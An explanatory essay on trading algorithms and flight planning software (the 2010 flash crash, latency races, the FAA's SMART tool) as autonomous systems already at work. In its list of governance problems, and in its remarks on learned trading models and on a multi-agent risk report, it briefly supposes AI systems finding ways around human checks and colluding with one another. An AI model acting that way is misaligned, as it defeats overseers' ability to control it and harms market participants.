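# Trading algorithms and flight planning systems as autonomous systems already at work

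## The question and the terms it needs

Trading algorithms are computer programs that decide the timing, price or size of orders in a financial market. Flight planning systems are programs that choose or recommend a flight's route, departure time and crew. Traders and airlines have relied on such programs for decades. People who worry about future artificial intelligence (AI) often ask what will happen once machines make important decisions without a person approving each one. Machines already do this in both fields, though to very different degrees, and the record of failures is long enough to examine.

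On 6 May 2010 a trader at an investment firm wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The trader could have sold the contracts in one block, given the order to a broker or managed the sale in person, but according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader chose a program that sent orders at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would offer 9,000 in the next. The sale took no more than 20 minutes, and nobody approved the individual orders. The account is based on the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the American futures and securities regulators.

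In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using a system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to find congestion before it forms. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual control facilities. Local managers there decide whether to adopt them, so a flight is rerouted only if a manager agrees.

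### Automated and autonomous

An automated system carries out a task by following rules that people wrote, without anyone approving each step. The 2010 selling program fits that description closely. An autonomous system chooses among actions in its domain, also without step-by-step approval. The difference is a matter of degree, because a program following fixed rules still has to work out some details, and an autonomous system chooses within limits that people set. The amount of control people keep is easier to observe, and three levels are enough to describe it.

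At the lowest level, the system recommends and a person acts. SMART belongs here, at least as the FAA describes it. At the middle level, the system acts unless a person stops it. The selling program probably belongs here, since someone at the firm could presumably have cancelled the remaining orders, but only by watching the market, recognising the trouble and intervening before the sale was over. At the highest level, the system acts alone, either because nobody has arranged for a person to step in or because no person could do so in time. High-frequency trading programs work at this level for any single trade because they react within milliseconds or less, although their owners can still switch them off.

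A system's level on paper may differ from its level in practice. Before SMART, Air Space Intelligence sold Alaska Airlines a program called Flyways, which suggests routes to dispatchers, the licensed employees who plan an airline's flights. In an example from Fortune (2021), the software might send an aircraft towards what looks like a dangerous storm because it forecasts that the storm will have gone by the time the flight arrives, while the dispatcher would rather go around. Dispatchers also know which routes the FAA prefers and may turn down a more efficient one that they expect the agency to reject. In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, they accepted 32% of the program's suggestions, according to Aerospace America. Flyways was therefore making recommendations in practice, and dispatchers often did not follow them.

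But the airline also expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the software. It might rise because the suggestions improve, because dispatchers learn which ones to trust, or because they stop checking. If dispatchers came to approve nearly everything without looking closely, a system that officially recommends would in effect act unless someone stopped it. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know whether dispatchers still catch the bad suggestions, as well as how often they accept suggestions.

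The same doubt applies to SMART. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace. On 10 November 2026, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended the system from the Washington area to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Twenty-four House Democrats then asked, among other things, how the agency measures the reliability and use of the system's recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a committee hearing on 1 December that the tool runs separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart, and that the agency was still validating it with airlines. When pressed for the benchmarks that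 would show the tool was ready to expand, he did not name any. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the committee, found the assurances insufficient and said that aviation unions were telling lawmakers the opposite.

The FAA reports that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by the time of the expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures don't show how often local managers refuse a suggestion or how closely they look at one before accepting it.

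A system's sophistication is separate from the authority people give it, and a very simple program can do a great deal of damage if it has enough authority. Of the two opening examples, SMART is by far the more sophisticated program, but it has no authority to move an aircraft. The selling program had authority to sell 75,000 contracts, even though it followed a rule that fits in one sentence.

### Milder and stronger autonomy

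The philosopher Michael Wheeler draws a related distinction in *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He starts from the idea that autonomy is control over oneself or over some part of one's activity, and then separates two kinds. A system is autonomous in the milder sense if people cede significant control to it within its domain of operation. Wheeler's examples include self-driving cars, weapons, medical assistants and "financial management applications". A fully autonomous agent, by contrast, forms its own plan for its life and revises that plan in light of experience and evidence. Wheeler argues that a machine would need full autonomy before one could take seriously the scenario in which a superintelligence pursues its own goals against human interests.

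Wheeler places both kinds on a single scale. For the lower part, he borrows three questions from the philosopher Margaret Boden about whatever directs an agent's behaviour: how far the agent's own past experience has shaped it, how far it emerged from within the agent rather than from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on it and change it. Each is a matter of degree, and an agent that scores higher on them is more autonomous. He thinks the scheme is useful but incomplete, because an agent could score well on all three and still lack a life-plan of its own.

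The selling program would score close to zero on all of Boden's axes. It learned nothing, a person wrote its rule, and it could not examine or alter that rule. A trading program built by reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by trial and reward instead of having its rules written by hand, would score higher on the first axis and perhaps on the second. Neither program has anything like a life-plan. Yet both can be autonomous in Wheeler's milder sense, which depends on what people have handed over to the machine, while Boden's axes describe the machine itself. Much of the disagreement about trading and planning systems is over whether the machine's own properties or what people have handed over to it matters more for governance.

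Wheeler also describes a dilemma with the milder kind. If a self-driving car must ask a person before it classifies an object or acts, it is not autonomous in any useful sense, and its owners lose the benefits they wanted. If it doesn't have to ask, the owners take on safety risks and hard questions about blame. The dilemma is more serious for trading than for flight planning. A trading program that competes over milliseconds would be worthless if a person had to approve each order, but a route planned hours before departure can usually wait for a manager to review it.

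Wheeler is not sure that less autonomy is always safer. He suggests, in what he admits is speculation, that a machine able to understand and reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings might cause less unknowing harm than one that cannot. Such a machine would need an understanding of people and empathy for them, and he notes that some commentators doubt anyone can give it these.

### Six problems

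A governance problem is a difficulty in directing, checking or stopping a system, or in holding someone answerable for it. Writers on AI expect such problems above all from AI agents, systems built on a learned model that pursue a goal over many steps with authority that someone has delegated to them. Six come up again and again:

1. The system acts faster than people can notice a mistake and correct it.
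2. The system pursues the goal that people stated, and the stated goal leaves out something that matters.
3. Several systems, each of them sound when taken alone, cause harm together.
4. The system arrives at strategies that nobody designed, including ways around the checks that people have placed on it.
5. Competition penalises any organisation that slows its system down or keeps a person in charge of it.
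6. When something goes wrong, nobody is clearly answerable.

Whether trading and planning systems already pose the problems of future AI depends on how many of these six problems appear in their record and how serious they are.

The 2010 sale is a simple case of an incomplete goal. The trader presumably cared about the contracts' price, but the instruction tied the pace of selling to trading volume alone. Volume can jump in a panic as well as in a healthy market, and a program with this rule sells faster in either case. The regulators' staffs later warned that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the amount people can buy or sell without moving the price far.

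Wheeler illustrates both speed and answerability with a road accident. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. According to the preliminary official investigation, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until about one second before the collision. The engineers had made automatic emergency braking unavailable in self-driving mode because they feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Wheeler lists the company, the designers, developers and engineers, and the safety driver as those who might be to blame. He rules out the car because it is not the sort of agent anyone can blame, and he doubts that one principle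 could settle every case.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is mainly about harm from sound systems. It sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that should compete, as in a market, may cooperate instead (collusion). Errors that are acceptable in one agent can compound across a network, and a group can develop goals that no single member has. Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. They also list the spread of accountability across many systems and parties as an ethical problem.

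Hammond and colleagues insist that these risks are distinct from those of less advanced technologies. But one of the studies they cite on compounding errors is about the market collapse of May 2010, and they recommend learning from financial market regulation. Their report therefore gives some support both to people who see the problems in today's systems and to those who expect new ones.

### What falls inside the question

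In trading, the question covers any program that decides the timing, price or size of orders, from those that split up one large sale to those that trade thousands of times a day. In aviation, it covers systems that choose or recommend routes, crews and slots (the times at which flights may take off or land). Most of this work happens before take-off. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a "planning layer" that leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers. The usual harm from a bad plan is therefore delay and expense, though a route through bad weather can also be unsafe.

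Flight controls and collision warning on board an aircraft are useful here only as comparisons, because they respond to one aircraft's situation in the air, often within seconds. Failures of communications equipment are outside the question. For example, on 13 November 2026, three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours. According to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*, the agency's preliminary investigation traced the trouble to excessive data traffic on its ageing telecommunications network, not to planning software.

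Three failures come up in almost every argument on the subject. On the afternoon of the E-mini sale in 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $400 million in under an hour after a faulty software installation sent out a stream of unintended orders. On 28 August 2023, the British system that processes flight plans shut itself down over a single plan it could not interpret, causing delays and cancellations that affected hundreds of thousands of passengers.

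People draw three conclusions from this record. Some hold that trading and planning systems already pose the problems on the list, and that society is living with early cases of what it fears from AI. Others hold that these are ordinary engineering and management risks, and that testing, limits, supervision and liability are known remedies. A third group holds that advanced AI differs in kind, because a system with broad abilities and its own goals could work against the people overseeing it in ways that no trading or planning program can.

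## How trading algorithms act on markets

A trading program affects the world by sending messages to an exchange. Most of these messages place an order or cancel an earlier one, and the exchange applies fixed rules to turn them into trades and prices. The rules are simple enough that Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, guess that most computer science undergraduates could program a basic version of them after a semester or two.

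### The order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock. The book lists unfilled buy orders, called bids, and unfilled sell orders, called asks. The exchange ranks the orders on each side by price, then by time of arrival. When a new bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, or a new ask is no higher than the highest bid, the exchange matches the two orders at the price of the one already waiting. Otherwise the new order joins the book.

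Suppose the book for one share contains the bids below, and a program sells 10,000 shares at once for whatever it can get.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| $99.90 | 3,000 | $299,700 |
| $99.50 | 5,000 | $497,500 |

The exchange fills the best bid first and works downwards. The seller receives $997,200, or $99.72 per share on average, although the best bid a moment earlier was $100.00. The 28-cent difference per share adds up to $2,800, the cost of selling everything immediately. The sale has used up all three bids, so the next seller has to accept a lower one, perhaps $99.40. This lowers the price for everyone else who owns the share.

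If other traders think the seller merely needed cash, they will probably place new bids near $100 and the price will recover. If they suspect that the seller knows something bad about the company, they may stay away or bid even less. The price can also fall without any trade. If the trader bidding $100.00 had cancelled, the best bid would have dropped to $99.90 at once. In a crisis, cancelled bids can therefore do as much damage as heavy selling.

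### Programs that carry out someone's decision

After someone decides what to sell and how much, an execution algorithm works out how to sell it. It splits a large order into small ones and sends them over time, so that new bids can arrive in between.

The simplest algorithm for executing a large order spreads it evenly over time. To sell 10,000 shares in 100 minutes, it sells 100 every minute, and it needs little more than a clock and the current bids and asks. But selling 100 shares can move the price when trading is quiet, even if it wouldn't when trading is busy.

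A second version therefore uses records of earlier days to forecast how trading volume will be spread over the period, and matches its sales to that forecast. If 30 percent of the trading usually falls in the last 20 minutes, the program keeps 3,000 shares for those minutes. It does badly on unusual days because it may keep selling according to the forecast after most buyers have left.

The third version trades a fixed share of the actual volume, as the program behind the E-mini sale of May 2010 did. It adjusts to the day's volume, but nobody knows in advance when it will finish, and its own selling can add to the volume that sets its pace.

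In each version, the program typically decides on its own exactly when to send each small order, at what price, and to which exchange. It also decides whether to accept the best bid or leave the order in the book and wait for a better one. People choose the security, the quantity, the schedule or rate, and usually a worst acceptable price, though the trader in 2010 did not set one.

Selling slowly is also risky, because news may arrive or rivals may notice the sale before it is complete. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) point out in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, a comparison of high-frequency trading with aviation, that another algorithm may detect a large trade in progress and profit from it before it ends. Many execution algorithms therefore vary the size and timing of their orders at random.

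### Programs that trade for profit

Other programs trade on behalf of the firm that runs them. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Its program might offer to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01. If one person sells to it and another buys from it, the firm makes two cents per share. These small sums add up when the volume is large. Knight Capital's market-making unit traded an average of 128,000 American shares per second in the first three quarters of 2012, according to Baxter and Cartlidge.

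A market maker can lose money if it buys more shares than it sells and the price then falls, or if it trades with someone who knows more than it does. Its program tracks the order book, the prices of related securities and the firm's own holdings, and changes its quotes without human approval. If it has bought 5,000 shares too many, it can lower both quotes by a cent, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers. People decide beforehand which shares the program may trade, how it estimates a fair price, how large a holding it may build up and how much it may lose before it stops. When it stops, its bids and asks leave the order book, which protects the firm but makes it harder for everyone else to trade.

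Arbitrage programs trade on differences in the price of the same asset. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues where American shares trade. If one venue has an ask of $100.00 and another has a bid of $100.03, the program buys on the first and sells on the second. Its buying pushes the lower price up and its selling pushes the higher one down, so the gap closes. This helps other investors, who get roughly the same price wherever they trade.

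The program has to judge whether a price gap is real, whether it will last long enough to trade on, and how much to trade. People set which venues and securities it compares, how large a gap must be to cover the fees, and how much risk it can take. The main risk is that only one of the two orders goes through and the firm ends up holding shares it didn't want.

People still choose trading strategies but leave individual trades to the algorithms. Baxter and Cartlidge described human traders as mainly setting and monitoring strategies, much as pilots and plant operators now supervise processes they once controlled by hand.

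### Why being first wins everything

Suppose the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago. A market maker elsewhere is still offering a fund that tracks the same index at the old price, which is now too low. Its program tries to cancel the offer, while other firms' programs try to buy before the cancellation arrives. All the programs receive the same public price change and the right response is obvious, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first. Traders call buying at the outdated price latency arbitrage, or sniping.

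The exchange processes messages about a given security one at a time, in the order it receives them. If the market maker's cancellation comes first, the buyers get nothing. If a buyer comes first and takes the whole offer, the market maker takes the loss and the other buyers get nothing, even if they were only a millionth of a second late. Human trading floors also gave priority to whoever came first, but computers apply that rule even to differences too small for people to notice.

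Firms have spent heavily on speed, paying for microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables, programs built directly into computer hardware, and space next to the exchanges' own machines. Around 2010 they commonly measured their speed in thousandths of a second, but by 2021 they were using millionths and even billionths.

For a long time, researchers could not see these races properly because ordinary market data record only successful orders and cancellations. A program that acts too late leaves no trace in the order book, but the exchange does send it a failure message. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where two of the three authors worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed British companies, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. Aquilina and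 colleagues counted a race whenever at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book, at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

The researchers found 537 races a day for the average share among the 100 largest companies, or about one per minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for about 22 percent of the trading volume in these shares. The figure rose to 44 percent when the researchers treated messages up to 3 milliseconds apart as part of the same race.

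The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They took about 80 percent of the shares traded in races but supplied only 42 percent, so much of the racing consisted of the fastest firms trading against other firms' outdated quotes.

### Who pays for the race

Market makers widen their spreads to recover what they lose to snipers. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about half a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of a percent) of the value traded outside races. Investors paid an average spread of just over three basis points, so an exchange that eliminated the races could reduce the spread by about 17 percent.

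A pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares in a year would, at these rates, pay a little over £300,000 in spreads, of which about £53,000 would be due to the races. That amount matters to the fund but is hardly noticeable to any one member. The researchers conclude that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it. They estimate the total at stake in the races at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure is much less certain because it rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange, and their range runs from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

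These costs are also small compared with what investors gained when computers replaced trading floors. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the change clearly made trading cheaper overall, although most of the improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Later investment in speed has brought much smaller gains.

The effect on prices reaches people who never trade. In the order book example, a sale of 10,000 shares lowered the best bid from $100.00 to perhaps $99.40. At that price, a fund's holding of a million shares in the same company would be worth $600,000 less. If the price recovers by the end of the day, a fund that values its holdings at closing prices will record no loss, but anyone who sold in the meantime will have a real one. The buyers gain by paying less, so a brief fall moves money between investors even when the market's total value ends up unchanged.

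### Why a firm cannot slow down alone

Aquilina and colleagues use a model to explain why leaving the race does not pay, even if the race wastes money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five equally fast firms compete. One of them has a quote in the order book, and when news makes the quote outdated, whoever snipes it gains £2.

Each firm has a one-in-five chance of being first, so a sniper can expect to gain 40p per race. The firm with the quote cancels in time once in five races and loses £2 in the other four, for an average loss of £1.60. It will go on offering quotes only if that pays as well as sniping, so it must earn £2 from ordinary customers between races to be left with the same 40p.

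A slow firm that offers the same quote never cancels in time, so it loses the full £2 in every race, which uses up its £2 of customer income. If it charges customers more, the fast firms offer them a better price. A firm that gives up speed therefore goes from making 40p per race to making nothing.

These sums exclude what the firms spend on speed. If all five slowed down by the same amount, each would still win one race in five, and all could spend less. But any one of them could then win nearly every race by becoming slightly faster. The firms may all prefer a slower market, but none can bring it about by slowing down alone.

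The same pressure for speed discourages anything that takes time, including safety checks. When the usual winning margin is 5 to 10 microseconds, a 20-microsecond check could turn a winning program into a losing one. Baxter and Cartlidge observed that high-frequency programs follow fairly simple strategies because there is no time for complicated calculations. Writers on AI expect the penalty for slowing down to be a governance problem, and high-frequency trading firms already face a severe one.

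An exchange can change every trader's incentive to race for speed. It can run frequent batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and match them together, so that arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage. Some exchanges have proposed speed bumps, short delays that serve a similar purpose. But as Aquilina and colleagues note, the firms that profit from the race have good reason to defend the current system, and in 2021 regulators had no common view on whether to intervene.

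### How much trading is algorithmic

The share of trading done by algorithms is hard to state exactly, partly because people count different things. Trading in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies is almost entirely electronic, but this includes orders that a person enters on a screen. Baxter and Cartlidge wrote in 2013 that most financial trading was automated, and that programs carried out the trades even in the relatively rare cases where a person made the decision. A more recent CNA commentary, *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, gives the algorithmic share of spot currency trading as 70 to 80 percent, but it cites no source, so the estimate deserves little weight.

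The London data support a more reliable estimate. No person can react within microseconds, so programs must have been involved in at least the 22 percent of volume traded in races. The true share was surely much higher, because execution algorithms and slower strategies can work well without winning a race.

### How much of it uses AI

A trading program may follow rules that people wrote, contain a model that has learned from data, or be an AI agent. Learned models range from simple formulas, such as one fitted to last month's trading to predict today's volume, to large neural networks that choose trades. Such a network may behave in ways its developers cannot explain, and might even learn to collude with others.

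The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the British financial system. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee saw little evidence that firms were using complex deep learning, generative AI or AI agents in core trading and investment. One important reason was that firms found such systems too hard to interpret and predict, and judged that the risks of using them for important decisions exceeded the gains. The committee did not assess how many trading programs contain simpler learned models.

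A newer survey, published by the Bank and the FCA on 26 October 2026, supports the same conclusion. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the 196 responding firms used AI. Among the 105 that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed AI agents. But the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy, which would be about two firms. Most of the agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions and carried them out. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 percent of firms expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or starting payments.

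Large firms abroad seem equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid their AI agents to make trading decisions on their own, according to the Vietnamese news report *AI trong ngành tài chính*, from Báo Mới. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 percent of respondents used AI agents and another 25 percent were testing them. The uses included finding data, drafting text, writing software and some trading-related activities.

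Surveys of this kind count firms, which can be a poor guide to what happens in a market. If six firms can win most of the races in London, a change of policy at one of them could matter more than the same change at fifty smaller ones. The British respondents also described themselves and do not represent the whole sector.

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) discuss a type of trading strategy, already in use, that uses a language model to convert news into numbers and trades on the result. They argue that a supervisor can check an ordinary execution algorithm against a fixed set of rules. This is not possible with a model that its owners keep retraining, which may behave differently six months after the firm approved it.

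On present evidence, the trading programs with the most freedom tend to be simple. Firms let a predictable program send thousands of orders without approval, but keep a person between a sophisticated AI agent and the market. Simple programs also suit the fastest trading, where a large language model would take far too long to answer.

The committee warned in the Bank of England record that adoption could accelerate sharply once better technology changed firms' view of the costs and benefits. It also doubted that firms would take full account of harm to others, such as markets becoming more prone to sudden movements. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in Portugal that investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research,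 but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, found that agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how difficult they were to control, both singly and in groups.

Some of the growth may also happen outside the firms that regulators survey. The CNA commentary describes a trading platform that its author, a river scientist who had never traded before, built in six days with an AI coding tool. The platform reads news and social media, uses a language model to estimate probabilities and trades around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30 percent of the accounts on one such market, Polymarket. That figure measures accounts, not trading volume, and most pension savings are in very different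 markets. Still, his platform decides what to trade as well as how, and he has no compliance department and no duty to report to a regulator.

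## How planning systems act on flights

An exchange executes any valid order that a trading program sends. A planning program affects a flight less directly, because people have to put its route, departure time or crew list into practice. Their freedom to refuse varies with the stage of planning, as an imaginary flight from Seattle to Reagan National Airport in Washington shows.

### Choosing a route

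A few hours before departure, an airline dispatcher runs a flight planning program. The program represents the sky as a network of points joined by short segments. For each segment, it calculates how long the aircraft would take and how much fuel it would burn, given its altitude, speed and weight and the forecast wind. It then searches for the chain of segments from Seattle to Washington with the lowest total cost.

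That cost consists mainly of fuel and time:

total cost = (fuel price × fuel burned) + (cost of a minute × minutes flown)

Time costs money because crew pay and maintenance rise with hours flown, and the airline has to rebook passengers who miss their connections. The cost index is the cost of a minute divided by the price of a kilogram of fuel. It is the number of kilograms the airline is willing to burn to save one minute.

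Suppose fuel costs $0.80 per kilogram and a minute costs $24, so the cost index is 30. The program compares two routes, with invented figures:

| Route | Minutes | Fuel burned | Total cost at index 30 | Total cost at index 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 285 | 11,400 kg | $15,960 | $20,520 |
| Southern | 280 | 11,600 kg | $16,000 | $20,480 |

The southern route burns 200 kilograms more fuel to save five minutes, or 40 kilograms per minute. At an index of 30, a minute is worth only 30 kilograms of fuel, so the program picks the northern route. With the same weather and aircraft, if the airline's managers decide that a minute is worth $40, the index rises to 50 and the program picks the southern route.

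The cost index also affects speed. At zero, the program plans the flight that burns the least fuel, however long it takes, and higher values produce faster flights. An airline's office staff can choose one index for a whole fleet. Pilots enter it into the aircraft's flight management computer, which uses it to set the speed for the climb, cruise and descent.

The cheapest route must also be legal and safe. The aircraft has to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, usually to divert to another airport, and still have a reserve. It can't exceed its maximum weight for take-off or landing, and it has to avoid closed airspace and dangerous weather. A heavier aircraft burns more fuel, and extra fuel makes the aircraft heavier, so the program repeats the calculation until the figures barely change.

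The software proposes the route, altitudes, speed and fuel load, but either the dispatcher or the captain can reject them. For example, the dispatcher can choose a different route, or the captain can insist on more fuel. Under American rules, the two share responsibility for planning an airline flight, and it cannot leave until both agree that it is safe.

They are less likely to question the cost index. The index counts passengers' time only to the extent that a delay costs the airline money. If a late arrival makes someone miss a wedding but not a connecting flight, the program assigns the delay almost no cost. This is a mild case of a stated goal that leaves out something people care about.

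### Checking and distributing the plan

The dispatcher files a flight plan, which describes the route, altitudes and times. Air traffic computers check that the plan is correctly formatted, that the route's points connect and that the route obeys current restrictions. They then send the plan to the control centres along the way, so that each controller has the details before the aircraft arrives. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, does the initial check centrally there, and the FAA's computers do it in the United States.

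At this stage the software only accepts or rejects flight plans. A dispatcher who disagrees with a rejection can't overrule it and must correct the plan or have a specialist handle it. The British failure of August 2023 happened during this kind of processing.

Even after a flight plan is accepted, a controller may clear the flight to follow a different route, and may change it again in the air to keep aircraft apart. The pilot normally has to comply, but can refuse an instruction that would put the aircraft in danger and can deviate from any instruction in an emergency.

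### Assigning a departure time

Air traffic flow management matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, mostly before take-off. If too many aircraft are heading for one airport, flow managers hold some of them on the ground, which is cheaper and safer than having them circle near their destination. The FAA calls this a ground delay program. Its software lists the times when the airport can accept an arrival, assigns each flight one of these slots, and subtracts the flying time to work out when the flight should take off.

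Suppose the airport in Washington can take 40 arrivals an hour, and a storm halves this for two hours. Eighty flights are due in those two hours, one every minute and a half, and none are due afterwards. During the storm, the airport can accept only one flight every three minutes.

The software assigns slots in scheduled order. The first flight is due 1.5 minutes after the storm begins and gets the slot at 3 minutes, so it is 1.5 minutes late. The second is 3 minutes late, and the third is 4.5 minutes late. The 40th flight is due one hour after the storm begins and gets the last slot of the storm, at two hours, so it is 60 minutes late.

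After the storm passes, the airport can again accept a flight every minute and a half. The remaining 40 flights were due at exactly that rate, so there are no gaps in which the queue can catch up, and each of these flights is also 60 minutes late. The first 40 flights wait about 31 minutes on average and the last 40 wait 60, so the average for all 80 is about 45 minutes and the total delay is 3,630 minutes.

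### Who bears the delay

Scheduled order is only one way to divide those 3,630 minutes. Flow managers often exempt distant flights, partly because they have to leave long before anyone knows how bad the storm will be. If every fourth flight in the queue is exempt, including the one from Seattle, all 20 exempt flights can land on time and the other 60 take the whole delay.

Another rule would favour large aircraft. Suppose small aircraft carrying 50 passengers alternate with large ones carrying 200. The 40 large aircraft can use the 40 slots during the storm and land on time, while all the small ones wait until the storm is over.

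| Rule | Flights that land on time | Flights that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled order | 0 | 80 | 45 minutes |
| Distant flights exempt | 20 | 60 | 61 minutes |
| Large aircraft first | 40 | 40 | 91 minutes |

The total delay is the same in every row because it equals the sum of the slot times minus the sum of the scheduled times, and changing the order of the flights affects neither sum. But giving priority to large aircraft would cut the average passenger's delay from about 46 minutes to 18. People on small aircraft would wait longer, and many of them come from smaller towns and have few other flights to choose from.

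People have to decide which of these rules is fair, because traffic data cannot determine that. The software then applies the chosen rule to thousands of flights. The FAA and American airlines chose scheduled order in the 1990s. Under the earlier method, an airline that reported a flight as running late could have it delayed further, so airlines had a reason not to report delays.

Queueing flights by their scheduled times also avoids the race for speed found in high-frequency trading, because an airline gains nothing by sending its message a microsecond before a rival's.

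Airlines have less power to refuse a slot than to refuse a route. A dispatcher can cancel a flight, ask for a change, or swap slots between two of the airline's own flights, perhaps to help the one with more connecting passengers. But neither the dispatcher nor the captain can ignore the assigned time, because controllers at the departure airport will hold the aircraft. The FAA's flow managers have authority over the program and can revise it or end it early if the weather improves.

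### Repairing the day's schedule

A late flight also disrupts whatever its aircraft and crew were supposed to do next. Airlines repair the plan with recovery software, which can propose delaying or cancelling flights, swapping aircraft, or calling in reserve crews.

For crews, the program first generates sequences of flights that each crew could legally work, given its location, qualifications and limits on hours. It gives each sequence a cost, which includes items such as overtime and hotel rooms, and gives each cancelled flight a penalty. It then looks for the cheapest combination in which every flight either has exactly one crew or is cancelled.

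The software cannot check every combination. Twenty crews with ten possible sequences of flights each would give 10^20 combinations, and a large airline has thousands of crews. The software uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most combinations. Airlines also commonly split the problem, assigning aircraft first, then crews, then passengers. This saves time, but a good plan for the aircraft can be a poor one for the crews.

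The result also depends on how far ahead the program plans. Suppose an aircraft breaks down in Washington before taking 170 people to Seattle, and the airline could replace it with one that was about to take 70 people to Boston. Cancelling the Boston flight strands 100 fewer people, so a program that counts only today's passengers will recommend the swap. But if the Boston aircraft and crew were also due to carry 150 people out of Boston the next morning, and the airline has no spares there, the swap strands 220 people in total. A program that plans two days ahead would keep the Boston flight, provided that Seattle has spares.

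Managers in the airline's operations centre can reject a proposed repair to the schedule, and a pilot who is too tired to fly safely must refuse the assignment. But rejecting one part may force staff to rework much of the rest, and they may have only minutes to do it. Southwest Airlines had this problem in December 2022, when its crew schedulers could not keep up with the changes after a winter storm.

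### From Flyways to SMART

Flyways, the route-suggestion program that Alaska Airlines tried in 2020, works at the first of these stages. Dispatchers turned down about two suggestions in three, which shows that they could refuse but gives little indication of how much time or fuel the program saved. The tool has since spread to other airlines, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, an interview with Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence.

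SMART, which the same company built for the FAA, applies a similar method to flow management. Flyways searches for better routes for one airline, whose staff decide whether to use them, while SMART covers the flights of competing airlines, so a better slot for one may mean a worse slot for another.

The FAA announced the contract, which pays for two systems, on 22 June 2026. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported that it is worth $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's press release, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes the larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, as the new technical backbone of the national command centre. This system estimates traffic and capacity from flight plans, schedules and aircraft positions. SMART, an addition to it, uses its data to adjust schedules and routes before departure. The FAA hopes to spot some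 conflicts weeks or months ahead.

The tool entered limited use on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington. At the launch, FAA head Bryan Bedford said staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes" and advising the command centre on weather, according to FedScoop. The tool was meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

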